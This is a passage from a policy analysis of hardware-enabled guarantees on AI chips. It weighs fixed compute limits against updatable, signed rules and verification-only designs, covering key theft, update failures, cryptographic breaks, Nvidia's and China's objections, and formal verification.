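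Amodei's September essay proposes three steps, starting with developers giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate their safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei calls the evaluators the key step for making commitments verifiable, so the plan begins with people instead of hardware. This may work within one country, but it is much harder to imagine the United States and China admitting each other's evaluators to their leading laboratories. FlexHEGs are meant for governments that want proof without giving such access. Petrie and colleagues accept that states might not need flexHEGs at all if they trusted one another enough to use simpler methods.

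*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined principles for legislation, including risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Amodei still wanted to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls, and welcomed White House steps towards a US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that the United States could start with domestic rules and later widen them into international coordination. It argues that domestic rules would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less advanced American models to learn from or steal. A domestic scheme could also test American flexHEGs before anyone asked a rival to rely on them. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) describes a scenario in which the two countries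 combine several verification methods after a warning shot, much like the incident that begins the third stage of Petrie and colleagues' path.

*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese reactions to Amodei's September essay were hostile. The essay also urged Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei admitted the need for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back.

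The objection also applies to the path from export conditions to a treaty, which relies on American-designed chips already being in the data centres that a treaty would cover. If the United States sells no advanced chips to China, Chinese data centres will depend on smuggled chips and chips from Chinese makers. Smuggled chips might contain a guarantee processor, but their owners would have strong reasons to disable it or hide the chips from inspectors. Chinese-made chips would have the feature only if Beijing told its companies to build it, and those companies would probably not start until an agreement was close. The United States could then update its installed chips to enforce the treaty, while China waited years for new hardware or relied on retrofits and inspectors.

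## What the ability to update costs in trust and complexity

A chip that accepts new rules needs equipment that a chip with a simple fixed limit doesn't, and it works only if more people do their jobs honestly and well. The table lists what an update channel adds to a chip whose circuits only cap the speed of its links.

| Addition | Whom people must trust, and for what | What failure would look like | How far it would spread |
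|---|---|---|---|
| Signing keys | Approvers, to guard their keys and sign only agreed rules | Thieves sign a rule that lifts the limits, and cheating owners install it | Every chip that accepts those keys |
| General-purpose processor | Its designers and makers, to leave out back doors | A hidden circuit lets somebody ignore the rules or sabotage calculations | Every chip of that design |
| More code | Programmers and reviewers, to find their mistakes | An owner discovers a bug and gets around the cap | Every chip that runs that version |
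| Trusted clock | Its makers, to keep it accurate and protected | A slow clock keeps an old rule alive, or a fast one locks the chip early | Usually one chip |
| Forced expiry | Approvers, to agree and sign in time | No new rule arrives, and the chips stop | The whole fleet at once |
| Rules not yet written | Approvers and future governments, to use their power fairly | A new rule singles out one country's chips or exposes owners' plans | Chosen owners, or the whole fleet |

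The last column matters most, since a single bug could free every chip that runs the same code. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state that openly broke a treaty might have thousands of experts look for one. Secure hardware also has known physical weaknesses, and they think states can probably defeat even the best enclosures available today. The cost per chip of doing this is hard to estimate, but it would determine whether a state could free a few chips or a whole data centre.

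### Stolen and lost keys

Petrie and colleagues' 2024 interim report left open what should happen if an update is faulty or somebody steals or deletes a private key. Requiring several signatures protects against theft but makes losing a key more serious.

Suppose there are five approvers. During the life of the chips, each has a 5 percent chance that thieves copy its key and a separate 5 percent chance of losing it. If an update needs k signatures, the chance that thieves obtain enough keys is

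Σ C(5, i) × 0.05^i × 0.95^(5−i), added up from i = k to i = 5

C(5, i) is the number of ways to pick i approvers out of five. Genuine updates become impossible once 6 − k approvers lose their keys, so the same formula gives that risk with 6 − k in place of k.

| Signatures needed (of 5) | Chance that thieves can sign an update | Chance that lost keys prevent all updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.00003% |
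| 2 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring all five signatures makes key theft almost harmless but leaves nearly a one-in-four chance that nobody can ever change the rules again. Approvers could reduce that risk by keeping spare copies of their keys, but those copies could also be stolen.

The 5 percent figures are illustrative, and the formula treats each theft as independent. If all five approvers used the same model of signing device, one flaw in it could expose every key. If the mathematics behind the signatures failed, a forger could produce valid signatures without stealing any keys.

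A thief also has to get the forged update onto the chips. Owners load updates themselves and can compare them with the published code, so an honest owner would probably notice a forgery. The greater danger is an owner who buys or steals the keys to escape the rules.

Approvers might also misuse their own keys. Anyone can check a signature to confirm that an approver signed something. But to prove that it did not secretly sign something else, the approver would probably need hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds its key, according to Petrie and Aarne.

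### A larger machine to check

Petrie and Aarne estimate how much work a flexHEG would take. Leaving aside the enclosure, which some fixed limits need as well, their figures are:

| Task | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Study existing processors | 2 to 4 |
| Design an open-source guarantee processor | 10 to 40 |
| Create a language for describing workloads and a system to check the descriptions | about 20 |
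| Translate ordinary AI programs into that language | about 4 |
| Write basic automatic checks | 4 |

The engineering work totals 40 to 72 person-years, and more sophisticated checks would take at least another 10. This is cheap for a technology company. Rival governments would have the harder job of reviewing everything these engineers produced, and then each update. Verification-only chips would need most of the same work, so much of the complexity comes from measuring what chips do. That complexity would remain even if owners could refuse every update.

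One precaution against back doors is to put three guarantee processors from different manufacturers in each device and use majority voting, so that two working processors can overrule a faulty one. But Petrie and Aarne note that extra suppliers may make sabotage easier, since an attacker has more companies it could infiltrate. A compromised processor might slow a rival's research by introducing small errors that are hard to notice, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges while they seemed to be working normally.

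Accidental shutdowns could also disrupt training. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run suffered 466 interruptions in 54 days, or about 8.6 a day. If each chip also had a guarantee processor that wrongly stopped it once every ten years, a cluster of 16,000 would have another 4.4 interruptions a day, an increase of about half. A speed cap built into the circuits cannot raise a false alarm because it involves no decision about whether to stop the chip.

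### Clocks and faulty updates

The shorter a rule lasts, the more accurate the chip's clock must be. A clock that runs fast by 20 parts in a million gains about 1.7 seconds a day, or ten and a half minutes a year. That hardly matters for a rule that lasts three months. But if rules carried exact expiry times and lasted only ten minutes, as Dalrymple suggested they might, a chip whose clock had gone a year without correction would treat every new rule as already expired. The chip could correct its clock from a signed time signal, but somebody would have to run that signal and everyone would have to trust it.

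Expiry also makes a faulty update a problem for the whole fleet. Most companies can wait a few weeks before installing new software while others discover its faults, but owners of flexHEG chips could wait only until their current rule expired. If the new version wrongly blocked a common type of work, rollback protection would stop them from going back to the old one. The approvers would have to sign the old code again under a higher version number, which would fail if the fault was in the code that receives updates. Petrie and colleagues list a safe way to recover from a bad update as a subject for further work. Approvers could limit the damage by staggering the expiry dates, so that a small share of chips changed over first.

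An approver with a veto can block even a sound update. Aarne and Petrie suggest that for operating licences, a signature from any one of several major states could be enough, so a chip would stop working only if all of them refused. But each state could then keep licensing its own chips after the others had caught it cheating.

### What Nvidia and China object to

Nvidia published its main objection to built-in controls in August 2025, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber. The post argues that such a control is a single point of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It points out that Nvidia's GPUs are also in CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems, and compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

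The post's main historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but let the government obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Nvidia argues that the government's access by itself damaged users' confidence.

The Clipper Chip is a good warning about keys held centrally, but it was designed to let officials read private messages. FlexHEG's designers want rule-makers to control which computations run, without being able to read the data. Petrie and colleagues would also keep the mechanism that destroys a tampered chip separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. An approver could still stop chips by letting their rules expire, which might be as bad for a customer as having the chips destroyed.

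In its post, Nvidia supports software for monitoring and "timely patching" as long as users know about it and consent. That standard could allow verification-only chips with voluntary updates, but would rule out chips that stop working when an owner declines an update. The post does not discuss rules that several governments sign and publish in advance. It also gives no evidence of how often such controls would fail, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips without restrictions.

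The post came out just after Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia. The Cyberspace Administration of China had demanded documents about a suspected back door in the H20, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) presents the post as an attempt to reassure regulators and the public.

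The H20 case complicates the argument for fixed limits as well as the one for updatable rules. Nvidia had permanently weakened the chip to comply with American export rules, making it one of the closest real examples of a fixed limit. This did not make the chip trustworthy, because the rest of it was closed to inspection and ran firmware that Nvidia could replace.

The questioning does not show that the H20 had a back door, or how China would respond to a guarantee processor that Chinese engineers could examine and that could be updated only with China's signature. The regulator may have had other motives, such as encouraging Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

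### Flaws that nobody can patch

The main security benefit of an update channel is that engineers can fix their mistakes, which has become more valuable as AI has made mistakes easier to find. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes most software as full of bugs that AI can now easily find and exploit. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies called for urgent work on cyber defence in an August 2026 letter. They predicted more attacks but said AI can also help defenders fix weaknesses that have built up over years. Owners of a chip with fixed firmware would face the attacks without being able to install the fixes.

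As a rough comparison, suppose a flaw in a fixed chip stays open for the four years the chip is in use. For an updatable chip, suppose engineers and approvers take one month to write and sign a repair, and owners have another three months to install it. Each flaw is then open for 4 months instead of 48, so the updatable chip could have twelve times as many serious flaws and still be exposed for no more time in total.

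This comparison favours updatable chips too much for two reasons. A speed cap built into a few simple circuits may have no serious flaws, in which case the factor of twelve makes no difference. Some attacks also do permanent damage, and a flaw that is open for a single day may give somebody enough time to copy a model's weights or the chip's private key.

Patching also works differently when the owner is the attacker. Most people install a security update quickly because the flaw puts them in danger. An owner who wants to train a forbidden model benefits from the flaw and can find it by studying the published repair. If the old version had three months left before it expired, the owner could use the flaw until then. Petrie and Aarne expect that companies under domestic regulation would look for firmware flaws they could plausibly deny knowing about. Approvers could keep the details of a repair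 secret until every chip had installed it, but owners would then have to accept code they could not read. Giving each update a short lifetime is a better solution, though it requires more frequent work from owners and more accurate clocks.

### Proving the code correct

Formal verification could reduce the number of flaws in the first place. Engineers specify exactly what a program must do, then prove mathematically that it always does so. Unlike testing, which tries only some inputs, a proof covers every input within its scope. In his 2025 talk, Dalrymple cited HACMS, a project the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that engineers can build software with no exploitable bugs. He was less sure that anyone could secure hardware against physical attack.

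Until recently, such proofs took experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. The proofs concern the compiled code, which is the form a processor runs. The work also uncovered bugs that people had missed for years.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes Claude's proofs that, at 239 chosen entry points, the programs exit normally, without crashing or misusing memory, for any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs assume a RISC-V computer running Linux. Nvidia already uses RISC-V, an open processor design, for the small control processors on its GPUs, so the method may suit a guarantee processor well.

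However, a program can run without crashing and still give the wrong answer. A counter that missed a tenth of all operations could pass all these proofs. To rule that out, engineers would have to define correct counting and prove that the code does it. A proof like this would be fairly easy for the update mechanism, because its main requirement fits in a sentence: install a file only if at least k listed approvers have signed it and its version number is higher than the current one. It would be harder for code meant to detect dangerous models, because nobody has defined those as precisely.

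AI-written proofs have an advantage when governments distrust each other. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it does not matter if the AI makes things up, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof. China and the United States would not have to trust each other's models to accept the proofs they wrote, but both would need to trust the checker and agree on the statement it had checked. That statement can still be wrong. As *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) warns, a proof's value depends heavily on how people word the theorem, and human experts often have to check the wording.

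Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that cheaper proofs could let companies stop racing to patch one flaw after another. Galois sells verification, but its argument is persuasive here. As proofs get cheaper, a regulator gives up less by choosing code that nobody can patch. Cheaper proofs also make updates safer, because engineers could prove each new version correct within a three-month cycle. Updatable rules probably gain more than fixed limits because they have far more code to check. Cheaper proofs would not stop someone from stealing keys or a government from signing an unfair rule.

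### When the signatures themselves fail

A proof that a chip accepts only properly signed updates assumes that nobody can forge a signature. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that gives reason to question this assumption. While testing unreleased models, each company had discovered mathematical flaws in some of the cryptography that internet security depends on. The flaws do not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and are not an immediate threat to the public.

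Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the statement does not name the algorithms and that neither company will publish its methods. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the affected algorithms include those used to sign chip firmware. Both companies had expected to take several years to move their own systems to the new standards but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, adds that the companies are restricting access to cryptographic research.

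Approvers could send out an update to replace the algorithm that chips use to check updates. But each chip would check that update with the old algorithm, so the update might not be a reliable fix if the old algorithm were already broken.

| What somebody learns to break | Can an update repair it? |
|---|---|
| The encryption of data between chips | Yes, if the chip can run the new method fast enough |
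| The signatures on a chip's receipts | Only if the chip switches before anyone can forge them, because the old key has to vouch for the new one |
| One of two different signature methods that every update must pass | Yes, because a forger still cannot produce the other signature |
| The only signature method that protects updates | Not reliably, because the chip cannot distinguish a repair from a forgery |

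In the last case, honest owners could still install the genuine repair if they received it in time. An owner who wanted to cheat could instead install a forgery with the highest possible version number, and rollback protection would then make the chip reject every later genuine update. Inspectors would have to examine or replace the chips by hand. An update channel can replace broken cryptography only while its root of trust (the permanent keys and code that check each update) is sound.

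Requiring several signatures gives no protection in this situation. A forger who can break the algorithm needs only the approvers' public keys to sign for all five, and those keys are not secret. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government before they told the public. If a treaty had relied on one of the affected algorithms, one approver could have known for weeks or months that it could forge the others' signatures.

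Dalrymple recommended in February 2025 that designers include their best hardware for post-quantum cryptography, "because you might need that before the hardware lifetime is up". An update can't add this hardware later, and without it, a guarantee processor that has to encrypt the traffic between chips might slow down the whole cluster. The permanent code that checks updates also has to support post-quantum signatures before the old ones fail.

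The advice was sound, although most designers were thinking of quantum computers and researchers found the December weaknesses by using AI to study the mathematics. The post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and do not share these weaknesses, but other post-quantum methods may fail too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. No systems in use depended on HAWK. The attack would have left a chip with only HAWK in its permanent memory seriously vulnerable, but not one that also required a second, unrelated signature.

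Fixed limits vary in how much they depend on cryptography. A speed cap in the circuits uses none, so no mathematical discovery can affect it. A fixed set may use encryption to recognise its members, and if that encryption were broken, nobody could replace it. After a similar break, an embedded off-switch with its public keys in mask ROM would accept forged licences for as long as it worked.

### Limits on future rules

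Owners would have less to fear from an update channel if the chips could reject some kinds of new rule. Aarne and Petrie consider a "ratchet", which lets rules become looser but never stricter. It is fairly easy to build, because approvers can get nearly the same result by making updates voluntary, since owners would install only the updates that gave them more freedom.

The ratchet protects owners from almost every abuse, but it also rules out most of the uses of updates. A cap meant to hold capability constant has to fall as algorithms improve, which a ratchet would prevent. Approvers also could not add a new type of safeguard or force owners to repair a flaw. A ratchet makes more sense for rules that start very strict after an accident, though even a strict cap eventually becomes too loose as methods improve.

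A permanent floor is a compromise. Suppose the cap starts at 10^26 FLOP and the chips reject any rule that would lower it beyond a certain point. If efficiency doubles every h months, the cap reaches the floor after

h × log₂(starting cap ÷ floor)

| Lowest cap the chips would accept | Time until the floor is reached at the 8-month rate | Time at 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP (a ratchet) | At once | At once |
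| 10^25 FLOP | 27 months | 12 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | 53 months | 24 months |

A floor of 10^24 FLOP would protect small developers and might last as long as the chips do. But at the faster rate, that floor would leave approvers unable to respond after two years.

Unfair rules are harder to exclude than strict ones. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone can write a precise test for whether a rule favours particular states. For example, a rule that slows one type of chip may look neutral even if only one country uses that type. They also suggest protections outside the chip, such as having states write limits on the system into their laws or constitutions and confine enforcement to specialised AI chips so that it never reaches people's own phones and computers. Such laws leave the hardware flexible, but a later government could repeal them.

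### The three positions compared by type of failure

| Type of failure | Fixed limit | Updatable rules | Verification-only chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves obtain enough signing keys | A plain cap has no keys to steal | Cheating owners can remove the rules from any chip | Cheating owners can install false checks and produce false receipts |
| Replaceable code has a bug | A plain cap has no such code | Every chip is exposed until the old version expires | Receipts are unreliable until verifiers reject the old version |
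| A permanent part has a flaw | It lasts as long as the chips | It lasts as long, and may undermine every later rule | It lasts as long, and inspectors have to make up for it |
| A signature method breaks | A plain cap is unaffected, but an off-switch may fail for good | Approvers can repair it only if the root of trust survives | Receipts become worthless until the chips have new keys, but the chips keep working |
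| Approvers cannot agree | Nothing changes | Chips may stop or fall back to a baseline | Chips keep working under the old checks |
| Authorities abuse their power | They cannot restrict chips already sold any further | They can restrict every chip or target some owners | They can demand more information, but cannot stop the chips |
| An owner defeats one chip's protection | That chip escapes the limit | That chip escapes the rules unless the enclosure disables it first | That chip can sign false receipts until inspectors notice |
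| The threshold becomes outdated | It stays in every chip sold | Approvers can correct it within one update lifetime of agreeing | Governments can correct it on paper, but the chips block nothing |
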